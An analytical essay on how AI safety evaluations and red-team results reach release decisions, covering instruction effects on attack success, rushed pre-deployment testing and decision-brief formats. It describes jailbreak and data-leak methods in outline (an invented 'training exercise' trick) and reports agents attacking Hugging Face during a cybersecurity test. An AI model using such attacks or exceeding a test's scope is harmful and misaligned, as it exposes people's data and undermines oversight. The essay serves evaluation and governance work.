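van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on large language models. They held the interviews by video between February and May 2025, each lasting 45 to 60 minutes, and asked about the evaluation methods people used, the difficulties they met and the organisations they worked in. The group included researchers, designers, software engineers, data scientists and marketers, at companies ranging from tiny startups to large corporations. The authors then coded the transcripts for recurring themes. Thirteen of the 19 had trouble defining what to measure or what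 counted as good, and one example was uncertainty over whether 40% was a good score or a bad one.

One interviewee, who worked on governance at a large company that makes case management software, tried to get her colleagues to agree on a measure but found that the designers, product managers and engineers were all talking about different things. They eventually settled on groundedness, meaning whether the customer's own documents support an answer. Product managers could understand it, and it was the option people "were rejecting the least".

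She then asked what the company would do if the groundedness score was 0.5. The developers did not want to answer, and the best reply she got was "we'll monitor for trends". When she asked whether a bad score would lead the company to withdraw the product, nobody answered. She worried that they were collecting data with no plan for using it and might ignore any result they disliked.

Depending on the formula, a score of 0.5 might mean that half the answers had no support at all, or that every answer was half supported. An executive could reasonably object to the first and tolerate the second. Even a precise definition would not have solved this company's problem, because nobody had decided in advance what score was too low.

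### Results that suggest no action

Seventeen of the 19 interviewees said they had evaluation results but could not turn them into specific improvements, a related difficulty that gives the study its title. Van der Maden and colleagues give two main reasons for it.

Feedback can be valid but too general to act on. A team working on a training chatbot showed it to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team had not noticed this and accepted that they had to act, but couldn't tell whether to change the chatbot's tone, its persona, the length of its answers or the structure of the conversation.

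Even a specific score may not show what caused it. A typical product combines a language model with written instructions, a system for finding documents, and many settings, and any of these might be at fault. One interviewee said it is very hard to improve a product that scored 4.6 out of ten without knowing why. Another described how colleagues react to a late finding that comes with no solution: "Nope! We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later."

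Some tests are also written for people other than decision-makers. The study cites an earlier survey by Zhou and colleagues in which 77% of respondents said they ran evaluations mainly to report results in academic papers rather than to guide deployment. Most respondents were academics, so the figure can't be applied to AI companies, but a good test may still not have been meant to inform a decision.

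In the invented example, the most alarming result is probably the easiest to act on. The company can block the training-exercise trick, ask the expert to try variations, and delay the release until she stops succeeding. The 24 automated successes may have several unrelated causes, so an engineer told only to reduce the 1.2% rate would not know where to start.

It is less clear how far the study applies to release decisions. Its interviewees mostly built products on other companies' models and wanted to know what to fix. An executive can delay a release without knowing which component is at fault, so the difficulty of finding a cause matters less for that decision. The groundedness story applies more directly, because anyone deciding on a release needs some idea of what result would be bad enough to stop it.

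The 19 interviews can show that the problem occurs in many kinds of organisation, but the figure of 17 doesn't show that about 90% of the industry has it. The researchers recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, which may have attracted people already interested in evaluation. They also relied on interviewees' accounts of their work rather than observing it.

One interviewee's team had partly solved this problem. They listed the outcomes they wanted to avoid, turned each into a requirement for the product, and tied every test to a requirement. When a test failed, they at least knew which requirement the product had broken.

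### How instructions change the score

A red-team result also depends on the testers' instructions. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 examples of AI red teaming, 38 by people and 190 automated, and found that the instructions varied along 13 dimensions. They ranged from freedom to look for any bad behaviour to several hundred words of rules about a single risk.

The researchers then ran an experiment with five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. They had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest added instructions for making the poison ricin. The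 same attacking model used each of the 45 sets to write 100 attacks on each of five target models, for a planned total of 22,500.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / in the middle / narrowly | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long text | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With worked examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

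These overall differences are moderate, but some of the differences within one model are much larger. Against GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time under the broadest instructions, 5.1% under the middle version and 5.3% under the narrowest. The paper's proposed explanation is that naming a severe harm outright triggers the model's refusals, while vaguer attacks get through. An executive who saw only the result for ricin would get a much more reassuring impression of GLM-5.2 than one who saw the broad result.

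Comparing models under identical instructions helps, but the result still depends on which instructions are used. On harms to autonomy, broad instructions gave success rates of 26.6% against Mistral-Small and 23.8% against the older Mistral-7B-v0.1, so the two look about equally vulnerable. Under the narrowest instructions, the rates were 21.4% and 9.7%, so Mistral-Small looks more than twice as vulnerable.

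Feffer and colleagues estimate that switching to a different kind of harm changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for switching to a different target model. On this measure, what testers look for matters nearly as much as which model they test. But in their statistical model, the four features of the instructions explained only about 6% of the variation in attack success. Adding the kind of harm, the original template and the target model raised this to about 10%, leaving most of it unexplained.

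The evidence is stronger for some features than for others. The researchers deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, but they did not vary length, examples and definitions independently. Whether a text had examples or definitions depended entirely on which of the five templates it came from, so some other difference between the templates could explain those results. One language model wrote the main set of attacks, and another judged them all. The patterns held when the team repeated the work with an unnamed commercial frontier model as attacker and as target. Human red teamers might respond differently to the same instructions, and the researchers say they want their simulations to encourage studies with people.

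The most useful conclusion for a decision-maker is that when an exercise finds few harms of a certain kind, the model may be safe in that respect, or the testers' instructions may have led them to look for other harms. In the invented example, if the automated attacks never included a fake training exercise, the low success rate would not show whether that method works. Feffer and colleagues call an attack success rate "uninterpretable" without the exercise's instructions. If a company can't release the exact text, they recommend describing the instructions along their 13 dimensions.

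### When experts need the raw record

Despite these drawbacks, giving senior people only conclusions, without the raw results, would be a mistake for some readers and some questions.

A percentage leaves out details needed to check a result or fix a problem. For example, an assistant that gives up on every task will never delete a record without permission, so somebody should read the logs behind the clean result on the 60 office tasks to check that the assistant did the work. Someone should also check whether the 24 successful attacks exposed real private data or whether the assistant made up plausible names and addresses. The engineer who has to block the expert's method needs her exact wording, including the two attempts that failed.

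Chou and colleagues note that screenshots, user reports and human review can all reveal failures that aggregate measures miss. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed someone who made a similar point about using a language model to evaluate a product. He got more from examples of where an answer was weak than from numerical scores, because he was looking for the specific experience that had disappointed a user.

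Some decision-makers are experts. A chief scientist on a release committee, for example, may ask to see the transcripts and notice something the testers missed. Even a member with no technical background may need to check a disputed claim, since any summary can distort the results. A one-page brief on the invented assistant could list the three results separately, with the location of the transcripts behind each.

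Giving people access to the record can cause harm, though. Feffer and colleagues read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm in the output of their own experiment. Some of the output also contained harmful information that a reader could act on, so instead of publishing the full set of attacks and responses, they offer it on request to researchers and to the safety teams of affected developers. A company has similar reasons to restrict access to its transcripts, but if the people voting on a release cannot read them, they have to rely on the testers' account of what the transcripts contain.

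## What deadlines do to testing, reading and judgement

A committee that meets on Thursday about a Monday launch has no time to read the 2,000 transcripts from the invented office assistant. A close launch date can reduce how much testers test and how much decision-makers read. It can also change how decision-makers judge what they do read, because a delay has become expensive. Extra days allow more testing and reading, but they may not improve judgement much if the company has already announced the date.

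### Less time to test

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was its first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a policy on testing models for catastrophic risks. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and testers then compressed the tests into one week despite complaints from employees. One unnamed source told the Post that "we basically failed at the process."

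A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also unnamed, said a week was enough to complete the tests, though he admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". In April he had agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team also held rehearsals and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

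The fallback plan seems the most sensible part. With a tested version in reserve, OpenAI could have responded to a bad result by launching a somewhat weaker model on time, which would have made the result easier to accept. But the plan only helped if a week of testing was long enough to reveal a serious problem. Employees expected the model to pass, and nothing in the report suggests that it should have failed.

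In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, and one person said that testers found dangerous capabilities two months in (Windows Central, *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*). If that is right, a two-week test of GPT-4 would have missed them. But testers in 2022 were starting almost from nothing, and people who already know where to look can find the same abilities much faster.

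Critics also complained that OpenAI had run its most demanding tests only on older, weaker models. These tests involve fine-tuning a model, or giving it extra training on specialist material, to see how dangerous someone could make it. A new version of the Preparedness Framework, published the same month, no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

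OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do, spent about three weeks on o3, one of the models at issue, rather than "just days". TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR still called this a relatively short time and expected that more effort would have got better performance from the model.

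METR's comment suggests that short tests tend to underestimate a model's abilities, because evaluators need time to find the instructions and tools that bring them out in full. People who misuse the model after release will have months to experiment. An executive can therefore take evidence of danger from a hurried test fairly seriously, but should put less trust in a reassuring result.

The table lists some of the more recent test periods that developers or evaluators have disclosed. It comes from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who compiled the list with an AI model, spot-checked it, and advises readers to check the original documents. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

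| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work; access began 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
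| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many developers don't disclose their test periods, so these few cases can't establish a trend, but they do show that a week or so is common. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the release and decided not to give a formal assessment, because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. That was honest, but it left Anthropic's leaders with no finding from Apollo.

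Days are also a poor measure of automated testing. OpenAI reports spending the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip searching for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. With 10,000 such chips, that would take about three days. An expert who has to think of a new kind of attack, or work out the cause of a strange result, can't speed up the work in the same way.

### Testing one version and releasing another

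A developer that wants outside testers to have plenty of time must give them a checkpoint while training continues. If it waits for the final version, they get the model that will be released but only a few days to test it. Red teamers worked with successive versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about two and a half months before the launch, while the preparedness team had a week for its evaluations.

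A former technical employee of OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to test checkpoints and release a different model. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Whether testing a checkpoint is good enough depends on what changed afterwards. Another week of training on conversational style, for instance, probably won't affect a model's knowledge of viruses.

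With GPT-5.5, the safeguards changed, which matters much more to a red-team result. Before the model's release in April 2026, six hours of expert red teaming by the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak (a way past the safeguards that works across many forbidden requests). OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that its own outside red teamers confirmed the fix. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI's decision-makers therefore had no finding from the institute on whether the new safeguards worked.

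Two months later OpenAI improved on this with GPT-5.6 Sol by giving METR the final checkpoint (METR, 2026). When that isn't possible, testers can do the slow work on an early version and then repeat the most important tests on the final one. They should state in their report to the decision-maker which version each result comes from.

### Less time to read

If testing overruns and the launch date stays fixed, there is less time to read the results, because reading comes last. Before the GPT-4o launch, the preparedness team warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that the group would have limited time to analyse the results. The group, a new board of advisers, received a scorecard of risks and told the company's leaders if something needed to change. The Washington Post did not report how long the group had, or whether its members objected.

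Late results are also unwelcome, which may matter more than the number of hours. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed people in China who red-team generative AI or do closely related work. Most worked at technology companies or universities, and more than half had under a year's experience. The interviews averaged 46 minutes. The paper lists 15 interviews in some places and 17 in others, apparently because the authors used the first two to refine their questions.

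Red teaming often came after developers had built the software (N=11), and sometimes just before its release (N=4). By then, a serious finding meant expensive rework. One outsourced red teamer said that on the fifth day of testing, his boss hinted that they should let the defenders (the "blue team") win to avoid trouble later.

Another red teamer worked on AI weather prediction software. His team made it produce fake disaster warnings, which the leadership at first thought might be useful for social media promotion. Then the team got into the back end and paused the sensors that supplied the system. The defenders could not fix the flaw, which lay in the architecture. The leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

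Those leaders understood the finding and wanted no more like it, so a shorter or clearer report would not have helped. An earlier test might have helped, because the company could then have changed the architecture before building everything else on it.

Staffing made it harder for red teamers to hold their position. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team. An executive who hears both sides in a short meeting may well give more weight to the larger and more senior group, regardless of the test results.

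This small study found its participants through social networks and personal referrals, and five of them were university researchers rather than company staff. It shows how late testing can create pressure to keep findings quiet, but not how often that happens, and conditions at large American developers may differ.

### Judging with a launch date in view

The evidence on judgement is mostly testimony. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, told a reporter in late 2024 that without "hard constraints" companies can easily persuade themselves to cut testing short to stay in the race. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests for catastrophic risks, disagreed, at least about his own company. Mint quotes him as saying that safety promises and financial pressure may be in psychological tension, "but there's never actually a tension".

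His team's work that October shows where such a tension could arise. The team was testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had to advise Anthropic's leaders and board whether the model was close to ASL-3, the company's label for systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Some of the protections for ASL-3 were not ready, so that rating would have delayed the release. Anyone interpreting a borderline result would have known that the stricter reading meant a delay. An honest person in that position could have skewed the result without noticing, though this doesn't mean that anyone at Anthropic did.

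Competition can also affect what people consider acceptable. An engineer at a Chinese e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that her firm would aim to be the second-least compliant on AI safety, because regulators would then be unlikely to single it out. Someone who thinks this way will compare a test result with rivals' results and may never consider whether users are safe.

None of this evidence is experimental, and it doesn't separate two effects of a deadline. People may judge badly because they have too little time to think, or because the consequences of saying no have become too serious. To separate these effects, a researcher could give several committees the same test report, vary the reading time and the consequences of a delay independently, and compare the decisions. We can't tell from interviews and news reports how large either effect is. The two effects would need different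 remedies, since a longer review helps people who lack time, while a fallback plan like the one for GPT-4o helps people who can't accept a delay.

### From warning to pause in the summer of 2026

Slow decisions can be as dangerous as hurried ones. The July dates in this table come from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, which METR also investigated, and the rest come from the company's announcements.

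| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test |
| July 20 | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible |
| August 6–7 | OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a separate model in development, and paused some work on it |
| August 18 | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training |
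| September 1 | OpenAI said it now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold |
| September 3 | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra |

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first moved quickly to stop its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then worked out case by case what could safely resume. The broader pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI did not say exactly when this pause began. If the two-week pause was over by August 18, it started by August 4, at most 15 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

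The decision on Astra took much less time. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reached its conclusion one night after a few days of testing, and by the next day was pausing internal work that did not meet its stricter security controls. One likely reason is that OpenAI had already decided how it would respond to a "Critical" result. Fortune (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing development at that threshold. After the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, staff had to design new rules while dealing with the problem.

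The comparison is imperfect because the two problems overlapped and changing every training system is a bigger job than pausing work on one model. OpenAI also told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, so it would be wrong to treat the whole period from July 20 to August 18 as the time its leaders took to respond to one warning.

OpenAI has since introduced a deadline that favours caution. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Time pressure before a launch usually helps the people who want to proceed, because the release goes ahead unless someone stops it. OpenAI has not published how often the rule has led to a pause, or whether staff follow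 it when an important training run is at stake.

### Protecting time for the decision

Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, before a company has spent so much on a design that nobody wants to hear about its flaws. OpenAI has moved in this direction. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal use and public release), with a safety review before a model can advance. Astra had to pass alignment evaluations before employees could use it, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

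Outside evaluators are starting earlier too. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, with access to training checkpoints. Transluce, another evaluator, plans a 2027 study of how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). That study could supply some of the missing evidence on judgement.

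Early testing has another drawback besides the checkpoint problem. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for the faults that the training suggests, and become less creative. A company may want some testers who have been involved for months and some who have never seen the model.

Conditions agreed in advance help decision-makers resist reinterpreting a bad result once a delay looks expensive. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), for example, states that OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below for risk after safeguards. But if a rushed evaluation understates what a model can do, the model may be scored "medium" or below when it should be higher, and the rule won't stop its deployment.

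Companies can also rewrite their own rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic had agreed to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities, then softened that language in February 2026. Changing a rule may be reasonable when the company has learned more, but a change made a week before a launch deserves suspicion. A company could require its board to approve any change and not apply changes to models already under test.

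Minimum review periods are the most direct remedy for a lack of time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. METR received GPT-5 almost exactly 20 business days before its release. The other test periods in the table above were much shorter.

A company can meet a minimum period on paper by counting from when testers receive an early checkpoint, or by including days when an evaluator had access but no working set-up. The European figure also covers evaluation only, so a committee could still receive the results on the last afternoon. A better rule would start the period when testers receive a version close to the final one, and set aside a few days after the results arrive for decision-makers to read them and ask questions. The period could reasonably be shorter for minor updates, since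 four weeks is a long time to test a model that differs little from one already on sale.

Staged release lets a company postpone part of the decision. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both released models to selected partners first. OpenAI kept testing GPT-5.6 during a limited preview. In a July 2026 post, OpenAI argued that companies can't foresee everything with a fixed set of evaluations, and should combine testing with monitoring and the ability to pause or reverse a release. But a preview only helps if someone can still refuse the next stage, and it has its own deadline once the company has promised customers a date for general access.

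### The cost of waiting

All of these remedies take time or money. OpenAI says securing its research systems after July caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A delay also keeps a useful product from people who would benefit, and testers are unlikely to mention those people in their report.

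Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued against imposing heavy burdens on models that are not yet dangerous. He worried that such burdens would make his company lose its place in the conversation about AI, and preferred to "clamp down hard when you can show the model is dangerous". This is a reasonable argument for approving harmless models quickly, but it puts the burden of proof on testers, who can't show that a model is dangerous if they have only three working days to test it.

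The best argument for speed comes from cybersecurity. OpenAI says its tests suggest that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so broad access gives defenders a chance to repair their systems first. If attackers will soon have a comparable model from another source, every week of delay leaves those flaws open for longer. How much this matters depends on how quickly defenders can make repairs, and many organisations are slow. The argument also mainly supports giving defenders the model early, which a company can do through a restricted release while testers and decision-makers spend another month on whether everyone else should have it.

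## Turning test results into a document someone can decide on

An analysed product serves a particular decision, so its author has to start from that decision. For the fictional office assistant, the decision is whether to release it on Monday. An author who keeps that question in mind can leave out most of what the testers recorded.

Other documents about the same tests have other uses. An engineer needs the transcript of a successful attack to fix the weakness. A benchmark table compares the assistant with rival products, but the committee is deciding only whether to release this one. A system card informs the public, usually after the company has decided.

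Advocacy is harder to tell apart from analysis, because both concern a particular decision. An advocate wants a certain outcome and picks evidence that supports it. A sales manager who writes only that "98.8% of automated attacks fail" is advocating, and so is a tester who reports the expert's 18 successes and leaves out the 60 clean runs. A useful check is whether the author would have written the same main judgement if they had wanted the opposite decision.

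### Raw and finished intelligence

Intelligence agencies distinguish between raw and finished intelligence. An intercepted phone call is raw intelligence. Finished intelligence is an analyst's account of what the call and other evidence mean, written for a reader who may have to act on it. *Objectivity*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US agencies, says that a 2004 US law requires a person or office to be responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective and independent of politics.

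ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 or ICD 203, contains the detailed rules. Analysts must put their main message first and keep evidence apart from assumptions. If a conclusion depends on an assumption, they explain what would follow if the assumption were wrong. They also consider other explanations and tell readers whether their view has changed since the last report. ODNI expects them to make difficult judgements even when those judgements might prove wrong.

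The directive also fixes the meaning of words for probability, because "likely" might mean 60% to an author and 90% to a reader.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
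| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence depends on how good the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate are. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times can have high confidence that heads has a roughly even chance. Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader could easily misread "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely".

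Unlike an analyst who studies a foreign army, a company testing its own AI system can change it before release. Options therefore deserve more space in a brief about an AI system than ICD 203 gives them. ODNI covers options only by asking analysts to address "factors affecting opportunities for action", among other things.

### A one-page brief

Suppose the committee meets on Thursday to decide about the office assistant. This brief reuses the test results from the earlier example and adds invented dates, costs, a disagreement and an email feature.

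> **Should we release the office assistant on Monday 16 November?**
>
> For the release committee, Thursday 12 November. The chief executive decides.
>
> *Main judgement.* A user can make the assistant reveal customers' private data by asking for help with a training exercise about data leaks. This worked in 18 of 20 attempts. If we release on Monday without a fix, someone will very likely (80–95%) take data this way within three months.
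>
> *Severity.* We rate this as high because the assistant gave out real names and addresses that the user had no permission to see, and a leak cannot be undone.
>
> *Confidence.* We have high confidence that the method works, because we checked the output against the database. We have moderate confidence in the three-month forecast. Our expert found the method in a few days, and we assume that some users will try something similar.
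>
> *Other results.* Automated attacks extracted private data in 24 of 2,000 attempts, and we do not yet know why. We saw no unsafe action in 60 ordinary office tasks, but a test this small cannot rule out a fault that appears in almost one task in 20.
>
> *What we did not test.* Monday's version can search email, which the version we tested could not do.
>
> *Disagreement.* The head of product rates the severity as moderate, because only customers' own staff can log in. We rate it as high, because the assistant ignored the limits on what each member of staff may see.
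>
> *Options.*
>
> 1. Release on Monday as planned. This avoids a delay but leaves the method open.
> 2. Release on Monday without access to customer records or email. We keep the date but lose the feature that most customers want.
> 3. Delay for two weeks, block the method and test the email search. We break a promise to three large customers.
>
> *What would change our view.* We would lower the likelihood if our expert failed in 100 new attempts, with variations, on a corrected release version. We would raise the severity if the method also exposed email.
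>
> The security team holds the transcripts.

The brief opens with the decision because the same evidence can be good enough for one decision and too weak for another. *The Illusion of Evaluation*, by three Microsoft employees (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026), makes this point. For example, one confirmed leak is enough to order a fix, but a company choosing between two versions needs comparable tests of both. The date shows how long readers have to ask for more evidence, and the chief executive's title shows who will answer for the result.

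The main judgement describes what a user can do and what will follow. "The attack success rate was 90%" would be accurate, but a reader would have to work out what an attack was and what it achieved. "18 of 20" also shows how few attempts there were, which a percentage would not. The pooled rate of 2.1% doesn't appear because the decision doesn't depend on it.

The sentence about the next three months is the testers' forecast, not a test result. The expert was looking for failures, and her 18 successes show how well the method works for someone who uses it, but not how many people will use it. Palia and colleagues warn against using this kind of result to estimate how often something will happen after release. But without a forecast from the testers, the committee would have to make its own with less knowledge. The testers explain what their forecast is based on, so a reader who thinks customers'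 staff are unlikely to experiment can adjust it.

Severity has its own paragraph because a committee may accept a likely fault if it is harmless, or refuse a rare one if it is disastrous. The testers also mention that a leak can't be undone. A fault that deleted records might be less serious if the company kept good backups.

Under "Confidence", the testers explain that they checked the output against the database. An agent's claim about what it did is weaker evidence than the state of the system afterwards. Palia and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reports issuing a refund when no money has moved. The section states its two levels of confidence in separate sentences and, as ICD 203 requires, leaves likelihoods out of both.

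The 60 clean runs appear fairly low on the page, with their limit stated next to them. If the brief opened with "no unsafe actions in 60 office tasks", a hurried reader might take that as the verdict. Leaving the result out would also be wrong, because it is the only evidence about ordinary use.

The paragraph on email is short because the testers know nothing about that feature. If the new version had differed only in tone, they could have argued that the old results still applied. Palia and colleagues call this kind of argument *evidence transfer*, and it requires the testers to list what changed and explain why those changes wouldn't affect the failure. They can't do this for email, because it gives the assistant a new source of private data.

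The document gives the head of product's reason as well as their rating, so the committee can do more than count who is on each side. Members can see that everyone accepts the 18 successes and that the dispute is about how much harm a customer's own staff could do. The committee could settle that by asking a lawyer or a customer.

The brief lists releasing as planned first because that will happen if the committee does nothing, although the testers probably like this option least. Each option has a drawback, including the ones that make the product safer. If the testers had left out the promise to three customers, the sales director would have raised it at the meeting, and the brief would have looked like advocacy.

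In the last paragraph of findings, the testers tell the committee what to ask for if it chooses a delay. They want 100 attempts because 20 failures in a row would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%. Setting this number now makes it harder for anyone to declare the problem solved after a few lucky tries.

A brief this short also has drawbacks. A reader can't tell from it how the expert worded her requests or whether the 24 automated successes have anything in common with hers, though the final line shows where to find those details.

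### Three proposed formats

Researchers have proposed standard forms for reporting evaluations, partly so that authors can't omit something without readers noticing. Three recent forms would give a release committee quite different information.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that readers should know the circumstances of an evaluation. An audit card covers who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout the card, evaluators justify their choices and state their assumptions and limits. They can add this information to an existing system card instead of writing a separate document.

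*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that gathers published benchmark results and their documentation. The software shows who reported each score and flags missing test settings, incomplete documentation, and scores that readers shouldn't compare directly. It has separate displays for researchers and policy readers. It also traces each score to its source. For instance, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of one version of that benchmark.

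Palia and colleagues proposed the format closest to the brief above, the Transparency and Decision-Relevance Record (TDRR), in November 2026. Each record has 13 headings and links one version of a product and one claim about it to one decision. In this table, a dash means a format has no heading for the item.

| Part of the brief | Audit Cards | Evaluation Cards | TDRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and date | Goal and context of use | Goals and context | Action, decision-maker, deadline, review date |
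| Main judgement | Executive summary | — | Narrowest claim the evidence supports |
| Severity and likelihood | Interpretation of scores | Risk notes on benchmarks | Severity, reversibility, assumptions about exposure |
| Confidence and reasons | Justifications, assumptions, limitations | Warnings about missing settings and conflicting scores | Grade for the evidence, remaining uncertainty |
| Tested and shipped versions | Scope of the test, access with or without safeguards | Model and test settings | Both versions and what changed |
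| Dissent | Independent review of methods | Differences between organisations' scores | Reviewers and their disagreements |
| Options and costs | — | — | Alternatives, restrictions, loss of usefulness |
| What would change the judgement | Conditions that make a result obsolete | Whether a model or benchmark is still current | Triggers for a new review |
| Who did the testing | Expertise, background, selection, pay | Developer or outsider | Reviewers, but not who paid them |

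Only the TDRR covers the options. It is weakest on the last row, the evaluator's independence, which matters because a committee reading an outside evaluator's report should know whether the developer chose and paid that evaluator. A company could reasonably use the TDRR for the decision and add the questions about independence from Audit Cards. Evaluation Cards would help earlier, when the brief's author is checking a claim that the new model is no more capable than one already on sale.

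Staufer and colleagues drew their template from 25 papers and interviews with ten experts, then used it to score 20 reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025. A report got 0 for leaving an item out, 1 for minimal coverage and 2 for comprehensive coverage. The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations, averaging 1.30. They averaged 0.35 on evaluators' access and 0.15 on how evaluators were selected and paid. These scores measure disclosure, so a bad evaluation could score well if its report was frank. For example, a company would get a 2 for review if it explained why nobody had reviewed its work.

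Reuel and colleagues based their framework on 52 papers and interviews with 10 or 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff (the paper gives both numbers). They ran the software on 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported comparable results, the results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. An executive who hears that a new model "matches" an older one on a public benchmark has good reason to ask who tested each model.

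These exercises tested the formats on existing documents and data, whereas Palia and colleagues worked through 12 imagined products, including a shopping assistant and a tool for clinical notes. They describe the TDRR as a proposal until studies show that it changes claims, tests or decisions. The TDRR is also long, so someone with three days to write a brief would probably fill in the headings that matter most and mark others "not assessed", which the format allows.

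### Results with and without safeguards

A developer can test a model's dangerous abilities with its safeguards switched off, or test how it responds with them on. A decision-maker needs both results because they measure different things. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies reported only one of the two.

They illustrated the problem with four models already on the market. They could not get versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with WMDP-Chem, a set of chemistry questions that relate to weapons but are harmless enough that models don't refuse to answer. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

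| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

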